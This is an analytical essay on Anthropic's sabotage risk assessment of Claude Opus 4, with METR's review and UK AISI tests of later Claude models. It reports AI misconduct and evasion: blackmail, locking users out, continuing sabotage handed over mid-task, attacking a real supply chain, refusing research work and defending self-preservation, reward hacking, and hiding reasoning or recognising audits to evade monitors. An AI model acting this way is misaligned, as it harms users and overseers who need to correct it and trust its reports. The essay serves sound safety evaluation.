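Even the lowest of these bounds is high for behaviour that could do lasting harm if it happened once. If Claude came across 50 such situations a year and leaked at a rate of 2.7 per cent, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 74 per cent. Anthropic would need about 30,000 independent runs without a leak to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

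The bounds also apply only to situations like the ones in the test. In the audit, Opus 4 frequently took very bold action when its instructions told it to "take initiative" and it found egregious wrongdoing by its users. In some cases it locked people out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Different instructions can evidently change the result a great deal, and a larger sample would not correct for testing the wrong instructions.

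This is consistent with what Anthropic claimed for the test. The company called it a small-scale pilot and wrote that its methods were far from able to rule out a rare act that takes only one conversation. The test is decent evidence that Opus 4 did not habitually leak documents.

### Could the audit catch a saboteur?

An audit that finds no sabotage is stronger evidence if the same audit is known to catch models that do sabotage. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether an audit could catch such models at Anthropic in January 2026. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Because they trained the saboteurs on records of real work inside Anthropic, the models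 mostly misbehaved on tasks that looked like the company's own.

Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He used a lighter version of the normal audit, with about 2,100 conversations that the automated auditor had generated from about 700 starting instructions. He identified all five models correctly. He estimated the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company at above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

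Five models are a small sample. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all five right about one time in 32, and an audit that caught only 37 per cent of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. The examples Bowman found are more convincing than his score because they included explicit acts of sabotage by all three saboteurs.

The automated auditor did much worse by itself, exposing only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which hid the difference between the saboteurs and the harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues noted that the automated auditor would have succeeded if they had compared the saboteurs with the released Sonnet 4.5. Even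 so, the experiment gives a good reason to keep people reading the conversations, which becomes harder as companies test more models more often.

The sabotaging models were also easier to catch than the kind Anthropic fears most. The researchers had not trained them to conceal their sabotage or recognise an audit. All three sometimes sabotaged work openly, including in some programming tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave Bowman more chances to notice. Treutlein and colleagues expected models to be much harder to detect if they only did slightly worse work, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, and had not seen their automated auditors investigate that possibility effectively.

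So by early 2026 Anthropic had direct evidence that its audit would expose a model openly trying to harm the company. It had no comparable evidence that the audit would expose diffuse sandbagging on safety research, the first of Anthropic's nine pathways.

### The British tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests run outside Anthropic by researchers at the British institute UK AISI. They simulated a version of Claude Code working inside Anthropic and asked it to help with research on another model or on itself. Some tasks were meant to provoke a conflict, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or less ready to report wrongdoing. Each one gave the tested model chances to do the work badly in ways that would leave the model under study less changed, or closer to the tested model's own values.

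They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases. People reviewed a selection of these and found that all the ones they reviewed were false alarms, mostly tasks that a model had done imperfectly for reasonable reasons.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the work. They sometimes defended self-preservation or whistleblowing by AI models as valuable, and sometimes argued that an AI system should not help to train itself. Sonnet 4.5 also declined to help the institute's staff format some text describing the scenarios. Open refusals weaken the test, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to do it dishonestly. They aren't sabotage themselves, since people know at once that the work hasn't been done.

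The researchers worked unusually hard to make their simulation realistic. On ordinary programming tasks, even the best model could distinguish it from records of the institute's real use of Claude Code with only 62 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise because the tasks themselves were so sensitive, and a more realistic setting can't fix that. If developers seldom let a model make decisions about its own retraining, the request itself suggests a test.

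In its next round, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 297 scenarios and again found that none started sabotaging research unprompted. Refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. By the same arithmetic as before, 297 results without sabotage would give an upper bound of about 1 per cent on each model's sabotage rate. But the institute built the scenarios by combining a smaller number of research aims and methods, so they overlap and the real bound must be higher.

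The institute also added a test in which it gave each model a record of earlier work with sabotage already under way, then watched whether the model would correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. Anthropic had seen the same contrast in Opus 4, which rarely began an escape but generally continued one. The situation is artificial, but less so than it sounds, because a company that uses several models may well have one take over work from another.

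When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, the model's private reasoning did not match what it told the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute did not know why. The difference matters because Anthropic was reassured in 2025 by how openly Opus 4 misbehaved, and an argument based on openness has to be made again for each new model.

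Opus 4.7's perfect score is hard to interpret. According to the abstract of the UK AISI report, the model also mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, and did so notably more often than the other models. Its score may reflect better behavior or a better ability to recognize tests.

### When the model suspects a test

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model that suspects it is being tested could underperform on tests of ability, or appear more cooperative than it is on tests of inclination. Evaluation awareness therefore threatens both the threshold decisions in Anthropic's policy and the audits behind its claims about sabotage. If companies can't trust such tests, they have to rely more on monitoring their models in use, which may also be getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in the institute's tests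 of models before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

Models differ in how often they say they might be in a test. Souly and colleagues found that the early Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 per cent of cases when it answered directly and 17.1 per cent when it reasoned first. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never did so, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test.

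If a model suspects very often that it is being tested, a finding of no sabotage could be weak evidence. For example, if the institute ran 297 scenarios on a hypothetical model and found no sabotage, but the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of them, only about 12 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If suspicion affects its behaviour, only those 12 are informative, and finding no sabotage in 12 independent scenarios gives an upper bound of about 22 per cent on the rate of sabotage in such cases.

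A model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it. Souly and colleagues often saw models raise the idea and then treat the situation as real. They also pointed out that a model suspicious of sensitive tasks in a test might be equally suspicious of the same tasks in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair sample of its behaviour. This defence is reasonable for work that companies actually give to models, but it is less helpful for rare, high-stakes situations, because nobody has real examples to compare with the test.

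Developers therefore need to measure how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic had given little or no estimate of this for Mythos 5.2. The company had reported that 43 per cent of its automated audit conversations with the model received a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. An AI judge based the scores on the model's internal activity, and a high score meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Taken literally, this means that the suspicion influenced what the model did in more than two-fifths of the audit conversations. Anthropic did not explain whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so cheema's complaint is fair. The 43 per cent can't be compared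 with the 5 per cent for Opus 4, because the earlier figure counted only what the model wrote.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can behave worse when it suspects a test, although people usually worry that it will behave better. During one of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers did similar things, though less prominently.

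The researchers recommended that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model believed the situation was not real. The advice also applies to the blackmail by Opus 4, which someone might otherwise dismiss as play-acting in a far-fetched story. Good behaviour by a suspicious model is weaker evidence that the model has no fault, because it may show only that the model can recognise a test.

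## Whether the evidence supported a "very low" risk for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic did not base its verdict on Claude Opus 4 on tests alone. In the pilot report of October 2025, Anthropic combined test results with its experience of earlier models, its monitoring and its security. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially if it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
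2. On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it may do clearly misaligned things in rare, isolated situations.
4. If Anthropic caught even a handful of unmistakable attempts at sabotage, it could withdraw the model, heavily modify it or watch it much more closely.
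5. A fairly modest amount of monitoring can therefore contain most kinds of sabotage, particularly those that take many actions or difficult ones.

Anthropic concluded from this that the risk was very low, though not negligible. It considered the argument strong when applied to sabotage that takes long, careful work, but weaker when applied to sabotage that takes a single act. So it also examined each of its nine pathways separately and rated each mitigating factor as strong, moderate or weak.

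### The evidence for the premises

Much of the evidence that Opus 4 was unreliable consists of ordinary mistakes. According to Anthropic, the model often made clear errors on long tasks, even in small programming projects, where the company had tried hardest to bring out its abilities. It sometimes got two- or three-digit sums wrong, called functions that didn't exist, or tried to collect payments through account numbers it had made up. METR agreed that the model was unreliable and had already made its own estimates of how long a task Claude models could handle, so this part of the case did not depend entirely on Anthropic's claims.

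Anthropic gave several reasons to doubt that Opus 4 was pretending to be weak. The company had trained it hard for reliability, which should make deliberate failure difficult. People also give an unreliable model less to do, so pretending would have reduced its opportunities. And Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend, so if its weakness was fake, models must have gone quickly from being truly unreliable to being capable of faking unreliability.

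METR wasn't convinced by Anthropic's points about training and lost opportunities. If the training had concentrated on short tasks, it would have done little to prevent sandbagging on long ones, and a patient model might want to look weak while it waited for a better chance. The trend is Anthropic's best reason, and METR itself found experience with earlier models reassuring.

The claim about concealment depends heavily on the model's written reasoning. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model does an ordinary task while secretly completing a harmful one. Opus 4 never got past the monitor when the monitor could read its reasoning, because it kept mentioning the secret task. Recent Claude models often did this even while writing that it was important not to. Opus 4 succeeded 17 per cent of the time without written reasoning, and 26 per cent of the time when it could reason in private. These rates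 are still low, but they show that Opus 4 was bad at hiding its plans mainly when it wrote them where the monitor could read them.

Anthropic based its claim about goals mostly on its audit, which had found alarming behaviour in extreme scenarios but no coherent hidden goal. It also observed in the transcripts that when Opus 4 misbehaved badly, it often did so cartoonishly and with less skill than usual, sometimes adding stage directions to the dialogue. If a model becomes less competent when it slips out of its normal character, a rare lapse is less likely to turn into effective sabotage. That would help with the cases the audit could not rule out, but the pattern is only an impression, and Anthropic noted exceptions. The company made no significant use of tools that examine a model's internal workings, so the claim rests on what Opus 4 wrote and did.

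Anthropic described its monitoring as incomplete. For more than 90 per cent of employees, an AI supervisor checked a tenth of the code edits and commands from Claude Code. In a pilot test on invented examples of subtle attacks, a supervisor caught half of them when set to flag about one in 1,000 actions in the company's real traffic. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough chance of catching any one harmful action:

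0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

If each action had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the company would have about an even chance of catching the model at least once in 14 actions, and a 95 per cent chance in 59. These figures are rough. The supervisor could see what the model had done earlier in the session, which improves the odds of detection. But people followed up only about ten of 50,000 actions a week, which suggests a stricter cut-off than the one in the test and would worsen the odds. Either way, this kind of monitoring would probably catch repeated sabotage but miss a single act, as Anthropic's argument assumes.

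The supervisor usually ran on the same model as the agent it checked. Anthropic found that it caught invented attacks about as well as a weaker model did, but relying on it to catch real attacks means relying on the claim that Opus 4 had no hidden goal.

### Sandbagging and self-exfiltration

Anthropic's argument looks quite different for a pathway made up of many easy acts than for one that begins with a few hard ones.

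| Mitigating factor | Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to want to do it | Strong | Moderate |
| Anthropic would probably notice | Weak | Strong |
| The model would be bad at it | Weak | Moderate |
| Other protection | Moderate: people take part in all critical research | Moderate: security around the model's weights. Moderate: limited harm if it escaped |

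Each act of sandbagging is easy, so the model's unreliability offers little protection against it. Anthropic relied mainly on its audit, which it thought would have revealed a goal persistent enough to affect many tasks.

The next most important factor was human involvement. Anthropic wrote that people frequently took part in and reviewed every critical part of its research, so selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. This is weak reassurance, because a safeguard planned for one month could take three while the company went on using the model it was meant to protect against. The estimate also covers only delay, and leaves out the possibility that the model could lead researchers to a false conclusion without slowing them down.

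Anthropic rated monitoring as weak against sandbagging because a model might not need to think about it in writing. If the reason to do poor work and the way to do it are both obvious, the model's written reasoning may contain nothing for a monitor to find. The company accepted that occasional sandbagging might escape notice. It also withheld another weak factor from the public version.

Self-exfiltration could begin with one rare lapse, and an audit provides weaker evidence about rare lapses. Anthropic was also not certain that Opus 4's limited preference for self-preservation would stay harmless if the model learned that the company was about to withdraw it. The case for a "very low" risk therefore depends more on detection. Opus 4 would almost certainly have to plan an escape in writing, would probably fail visibly more often than it succeeded, and might well be working in a tool where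 an employee could watch it.

Anthropic also required a second person's approval for access to model weights, and made these very large files harder to steal by limiting how fast data could leave its data centres. It had not directly tested whether Opus 4 could get past these controls, but judged this unlikely, though not impossible, for an agent with a typical technical employee's permissions. According to an appendix, most Claude Code users let the tool change code and run some of it without asking them each time, even when they held special permissions that needed a second person's approval. This weakens that safeguard, because nobody may be checking what the model does with the access once it is approved.

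Anthropic's final point about self-exfiltration is less persuasive. The company suggested that catching an escape attempt might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it, since Anthropic would learn something important about its model. This could be true of a model as limited as Opus 4, which would struggle to pay for its own computing power, but it is a poor reason to worry less about a model that could cover that expense.

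If the audit was wrong about the model's goals, the case against sandbagging would lose its only strong factor, while the case against self-exfiltration would lose one moderate factor and keep several others. Leaks had the weakest protection of the nine pathways, with one moderate factor and four weak ones, and Anthropic thought they were the most likely to lead to a significant incident with Opus 4.

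### When the conclusion would lapse

Anthropic listed 13 assumptions behind its conclusion, each with examples of events that would call it into question unless the company investigated further. Besides the jumps in ability and training mentioned earlier, they include these:

| Assumption | An event that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| The audit can find dangerous goals | Researchers build a model of similar ability that evades every audit method and could still follow one of the pathways |
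| The sabotage tests measure the model's real ability | A new method cuts the failure rate on one of them to less than half that of Opus 4 |
| People can read most of the model's reasoning | A competitive new model does dramatically more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read |
| The model is not hiding its abilities | Its skill at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning and then declines without a clear explanation |
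| Experts check safety research | Models do nearly all the important work in some critical area, and no expert routinely reviews it in depth |
| The weights are hard to steal | A model of similar ability manages to copy them out |
| No major government depends on Claude for important decisions | A credible report emerges that a government using Claude depends on any AI language model in this way |

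The list is one of the best parts of the document because it commits Anthropic in advance to what would count against its conclusion. Outsiders can also use the list. For example, the pilot's conclusion would have been weaker if the saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues trained had escaped the audit. But outsiders cannot see whether experts still review critical research or whether a model's skills declined during training, so for several conditions they have to rely on Anthropic to report evidence against its own conclusion.

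Opus 4.1 passed this check. Anthropic expected the way it had built the model to leave its behaviour largely unchanged, and found no major new cause for concern in a lighter audit. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, already on the market when the report appeared, did not pass. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more likely to recognise tests. Anthropic thought that covering them would take "at least minor revisions". It also saw their awareness of tests as a warning sign, because it expected that models would fairly soon be able to subvert many of its assessments on purpose.

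### METR's objections

METR agreed with the overall conclusion, with Anthropic's judgement on each of the nine pathways, and with the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable. It "mostly" agreed with the claims about concealment and goals. Its final review raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. Anthropic had revised its report between the two versions. Some of the issues in the final review were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more issues than the difference between the totals.

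| Anthropic's position | METR's objection | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 could not hide a deceptive motive everywhere without reasoning about it in writing | Hiding a simple motive might come naturally or through training, with no written reasoning | Significant |
| Opus 4 could not recognise tests reliably enough to distort the audit | It might have learned to recognise them without reasoning about it | Significant |
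| Targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoned training data would take fairly complex actions | Anthropic did not explain how it had judged this | Significant |
| The audit's methods had found faults that researchers planted in earlier exercises | Those faults were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them says little about subtle or rare ones | Minor |
| Opus 4 was not learning to hide its reward hacking | Anthropic's evidence does not clearly distinguish hiding from real improvement | Minor |

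METR disagreed mainly about what it called "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Opus 4 may have needed written reasoning to plan the theft of its own weights, but not to leave an awkward fact out of an answer. Anthropic had shown that the model was bad at hiding complex plans, and assumed from this that it would also be bad at hiding a motive. METR was right that this doesn't follow. The mistake matters most for diffuse sandbagging, which consists of simple acts, and Anthropic partly conceded the point in its own discussion of that pathway.

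On evaluation awareness, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could fool the audit only by behaving well in hundreds of simulated settings without once giving itself away, which seemed beyond a model that made so many mistakes. METR replied that recognising a test may be a simple task, in which case the evidence about complex tasks doesn't apply.

One of Anthropic's own results supports METR here. In a simple game, the model had to output the word for a backdoor at least once, but never in a round that the company audited. When the audited messages came from recognisable tests and the others from real users, Opus 4 won 75.3 per cent of the longest games without any written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had won 6.3 per cent. Those games had 5,000 rounds, of which about 500 were audited. If *q* is the chance of a slip in one audited round, and slips are independent, then winning three-quarters of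 the games requires

(1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰ ≥ 0.753, so *q* ≤ 0.00057

That is at most one slip in about 1,760 audited rounds, from a model that was supposedly too unreliable to behave differently in tests. Anthropic called the improvement "concerning", but pointed out that the test messages were easy to tell apart from real ones. The model also had information that it was playing a game and how to win, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4 was deceiving the audit, only that its general unreliability was a weak reason to think it couldn't.

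METR's objection about difficulty matters here because Anthropic could use the model's weakness as protection only where sabotage was hard.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about reward hacking, which METR thought was one of the most concrete ways Opus 4 could be misaligned. Anthropic had trained the model not to cheat on programming tasks, using the cheating that Anthropic caught. Such training could make a model cheat less or hide its cheating better. Anthropic expected a model that was hiding its cheating to stop mentioning it in its reasoning but keep cheating in its code. Instead, the rates of cheating found in the reasoning and in the code fell together. METR did not think it obvious that hiding would produce the pattern Anthropic expected. Both rates would also fall if a model got better at disguising its cheating in both places, because Anthropic could count only what it caught.

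METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, given Opus 4's limited capabilities and how earlier models had behaved. Neither Anthropic nor METR put a number on the risk, so they agreed only on a verbal description. METR's wording varied, with "very low" in the body of its review and "low" in the summary.

### The training pressure on written reasoning

METR made its most useful discovery by asking a follow-up question. Early in its review, it had asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions about Opus 4, several of which concerned the model's written reasoning. For instance, METR wanted to know whether training had directly rewarded reasoning that people approved of, or penalised the model for writing about deception, scheming or reward hacking.

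Such penalties can backfire. The developer wants the model to stop planning harm, but the model can also avoid the penalty by no longer writing its plans down. Its reasoning will look harmless in either case, so a monitor that reads it will give the developer false comfort.

Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found evidence that it might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and might have made the reasoning less faithful in other ways. Anthropic attributed its first answer to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions.

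Anthropic had already moved away from this kind of training for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 so that it could trust their reasoning more later. METR's questions sped up some of the changes. Anthropic also used the Haiku 4.5 system card to describe how it had handled the problem. It did not adopt a strict rule against such pressure. METR, which had recommended avoiding it where possible, called the steps promising.

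It is unclear how much the pressure weakened the case for Opus 4. In SHADE-Arena, the model kept writing about its secret task even when instructed not to, so training had evidently not taught it to keep complex plans out of its reasoning. But Anthropic's tests had already shown that the reasoning often left out things that influenced the model's answers. So while a sinister plan in the reasoning would have been good evidence of a problem, the absence of one was weaker evidence that there was no problem.

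In the later experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, an employee in a simulated conversation ordered one of the trained saboteurs to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, but in its reasoning it had considered that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. If training had taught it to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning, an auditor would have seen only the refusal, which looks like good behaviour.

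### Who checked the report

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Hubinger leads the team, and in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* he said that part of its work comes from a requirement for internal review in the company's updated RSP. The reviewers could see everything that the people who wrote the report had seen. According to Bowman, they checked the facts, analysed many of the results themselves and wrote what amounted to a critique. They disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

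Bowman and colleagues wrote that the internal reviewers and METR both endorsed the risk assessment, doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and suggested improvements for future reports. The authors largely agreed with the reviewers but did not accept every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

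The internal team was well placed to find technical mistakes, but its members worked for the company whose model they were judging, and worked closely with the people they were criticising. Three months later, Hubinger published the saboteur experiment with three of the pilot report's four authors. Such ties are normal in a small field and don't mean that the review was lenient, but they do mean that only METR could offer an outside view.

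Bowman said METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic. From 20 August 2025 METR could read the unredacted report, and it also saw the draft internal review and samples of data from the alignment tests. Anthropic allowed it to talk to Apollo Research about the early version of Opus 4. METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified on balance.

Outsiders can verify less of this process than METR could, because Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain private, except the one about training pressure, which METR described. METR wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview staff who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the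 company's.

One interview is very little evidence about a company of that size. More interviews would have helped expose a deliberate lie, but they would have helped less in catching a mistake that many employees shared. The wrong answer about training seems to have been closer to a shared mistake. METR also could not check Anthropic's estimate of how much effective compute separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 3.7. That estimate mattered because Anthropic drew much of its confidence from the claim that Opus 4 was only a moderate step up from a model it knew well.

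Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR wrote that the process had not affected its conclusions or tone. The two sides had only an informal understanding that the review was meant to protect confidential information. An outside reviewer that depends on a company's goodwill for future access may also soften its criticism without being asked. There is no sign that METR did so here, and its published objections are specific and sometimes blunt.

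METR critiqued a case that Anthropic had written and did not build its own estimate of the risk. A few of its staff had commented informally on drafts before the official review began, and Anthropic revised the text several times in response to both teams. That probably made the report better, but it also meant that the reviewers were partly judging a document they had helped to improve. The process was closer to thorough peer review than to an inspection. It corrected an important error, but only because Anthropic looked into METR's question and reported an answer that weakened its own case.

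### How much depends on a weak model

The evidence gives good reason to believe that Opus 4 was not carrying out a long, complicated secret plan. The model was not reliable enough for such a plan, which would probably also have left traces in its reasoning, its actions or the company's logs. The evidence is less reassuring about a single damaging act or consistently mediocre work on safety research. For those risks, Anthropic relied mostly on its finding that the model had no lasting harmful goals.

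That finding depends on the model's weakness too. Anthropic trusted the audit and simple monitors partly because it thought Opus 4 was not capable enough to deceive them. It acknowledged that the model's limits played a central role in many of its arguments, even where it did not list them as a mitigating factor. The three main claims therefore provide less protection than three independent ones would. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong one time in 1,000. If being wrong about the model's abilities meant being wrong about the other two as well, all three could be wrong one time in ten.

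Protection that depends on a model's limited abilities can also disappear quickly. If a plan has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole plan about 21 per cent of the time and leave evidence of many failures. At 99.5 per cent per step, it will succeed about 86 per cent of the time, so an improvement in reliability that users would welcome would remove most of the safety margin.

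Anthropic expected this, and wrote that it would have to substantially strengthen both its alignment assessments and its safeguards for near-future models. In its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic no longer began its list of main claims with the model's weakness.

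## Whether the definition protects the public or the company

Anthropic's estimate of "very low" risk covers only what the company chose to count as sabotage. Anthropic counted damage to its own competitive position as a route to catastrophe, and it treated its ban on using Claude to build competing models as a safeguard. It left out harm that people direct, including any harm Anthropic itself might tell Claude to cause. There is a safety argument for each choice, but each also suits the company.

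### Leaks and the value of Anthropic's success

Most of the nine pathways would worry someone who had no opinion about Anthropic. The leak pathway matters mainly to someone who thinks well of the company. Anthropic argued roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4 publishes internal material, such as messages, strategy documents, technical methods or code.
2. Competitors can use this material, so Anthropic loses some of its advantage over them.
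3. Anthropic becomes less effective as an organisation.
4. Anthropic's effectiveness, on balance, lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe.
5. The leak therefore raises that risk.

Anthropic introduced the fourth step with the words "granting our assumption" and did not argue for it. The step is plausible if the company does safety research that nobody else would do, or makes its competitors more careful. If Anthropic's main effect is to speed up the race to build powerful AI, the step is false, and a leak that set the company back might reduce the risk.

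Even if the assumption is true of the company as a whole, it may not be true of everything a model could leak. A stolen marketing plan would cost Anthropic money without doing much to its safety research. A leak might also tell the public something it needs to know. If Claude published proof that Anthropic had concealed a failed safety test, the company would lose customers, but regulators would learn of a real danger. A fuller account would look like this:

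change in risk = safety work lost + help to less careful developers − dangers exposed

Anthropic's argument covers only the first term. Anthropic could have made a better argument from the second term, because published training methods could help a careless developer build a more capable model sooner, whether or not Anthropic is good for the world. But that argument applies only to technical secrets, and Anthropic's list also included strategy documents and internal communications.

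One outside reader otherwise praised the pilot report but was not very persuaded that leaks were an important threat of this kind, and had seldom seen anyone else discuss them as one. METR raised no significant issue with the leak pathway and agreed that it contributed little to the risk of catastrophe. METR's agreement does not endorse Anthropic's assumption, because it is even easier to agree that leaks add little risk if the assumption is false.

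Anthropic considered this pathway the least well mitigated, but expected a leak to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct pathways. It was not confident in any ranking of the nine pathways that considered both likelihood and severity. Most of its technical employees, and any AI agent working with their access, could collect a lot of sensitive information, though customer data was much more strictly protected. Anthropic investigated leaks mainly to deter its staff. It thought these investigations might also expose a model that leaked a little at a time, but would not stop one that published a large batch at once. It hoped Claude would be less inclined to leak from a company where people debate decisions openly, but admitted that written debate gives the model more arguments against any particular decision.

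The pathway brought Anthropic little practical benefit and made the company's protections look worse. Anthropic dropped it from the list in February 2026. Still, its inclusion shows how readily the company treated its own success as a public good.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic gave two separate reasons for removing text, either that it would directly help people misuse AI or that it would give away commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify the loss. If losing trade secrets raises the risk of a catastrophe, then so does publishing them, and Anthropic could have defended almost any redaction as a safety measure, but it did not use that argument.

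The redactions covered technical details of four kinds:

- how Anthropic filters its training data
- how it trains its models
- how its models differ from one generation to the next
- how far its internal research had got.

Anthropic asked METR to judge the extent of the redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found that the redacted details would plausibly help competitors, and that publishing them would do little for transparency or safety, or might even do harm. Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text, so readers could tell that the rest was complete.

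The only redactions METR considered material to its assessment concerned how much Opus 4 differed from Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4.1 from Opus 4. METR thought withholding the figures was appropriate but recommended that Anthropic summarise them. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, and added some detail about Opus 4.1.

This seems a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic based much of its confidence on similarity to earlier models, and the compromise leaves the public with no figure for that similarity. Readers also can't judge how well the data filters would stop a model from poisoning its successor's training. A description of the filters could help someone get around them, which is a safety reason to keep that detail private.

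Anthropic applied the same rule to its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated it in its April update on Claude Mythos Preview. Under the rule, the company weighs its own commercial interest against the public benefit, and reviewers comment on the result. So far there is little sign that Anthropic has used the rule to hide embarrassing facts. In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revealed an unreleased internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi thought the August report contained a lot of alarming information that Anthropic had not been obliged to publish, and was moderately reassured, assuming the company had not silently left out the worst.

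### The ban on building competing models

One of the nine pathways is sabotage by Claude at another company that can train frontier models. Anthropic considered this unlikely partly because it expected competitors to use Claude only for testing or small-scale casual work. It added that its terms of service forbid customers from using its tools to develop competing frontier models. Customer privacy limits how well this ban can be enforced, but Anthropic thought it would probably prevent at least large, long-running uses.

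The ban reduces this particular risk, because Claude cannot corrupt research at a company that doesn't use it. The effect on overall risk is less clear, because a competitor that can't use Claude will use another model, perhaps its own, which may be no better aligned.

The ban is also poorly matched to the risk of sabotage. A rule designed only to prevent sabotage would depend on how much access a customer gave Claude and how closely people monitored Claude's work. That rule would allow a competitor with excellent monitoring to use the model, and restrict a careless customer in any industry. Anthropic's rule depends on whether the customer is building a competing model, which is the test a company would choose if it wanted to protect its market.

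By June 2026, Anthropic had a better safety argument for the ban. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up their own development and said it wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". If progress is dangerously fast, refusing to speed it up makes sense whoever benefits commercially. It is less obvious that a company willing to break Anthropic's terms is also reckless about safety, since it might just think the terms are unfair.

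In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) replied "Why not both?" to the suggestion that Anthropic's talk of safety hides an anti-competitive motive. Breunig is probably right, but a rule that serves both purposes gives Anthropic no commercial reason to check whether the safety benefit is real.

### Harm that people direct

Anthropic kept the subject manageable by leaving harm that people intend out of its 2025 definition, since an alignment audit can reveal something about a model's goals but not what an executive might order it to do. The exclusion applies to harm intended by Anthropic itself as well as by criminals and foreign spies.

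Suppose Anthropic's leaders told Claude to slant its advice to government officials so that a new law favoured the company. The officials would act on distorted information, as they would if Claude had slanted its advice for its own ends. Under the definition, only the second case would be sabotage, because in the first Claude would be doing what its developer intended. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done anything like this, but the 2025 report offers no assurance that it couldn't.

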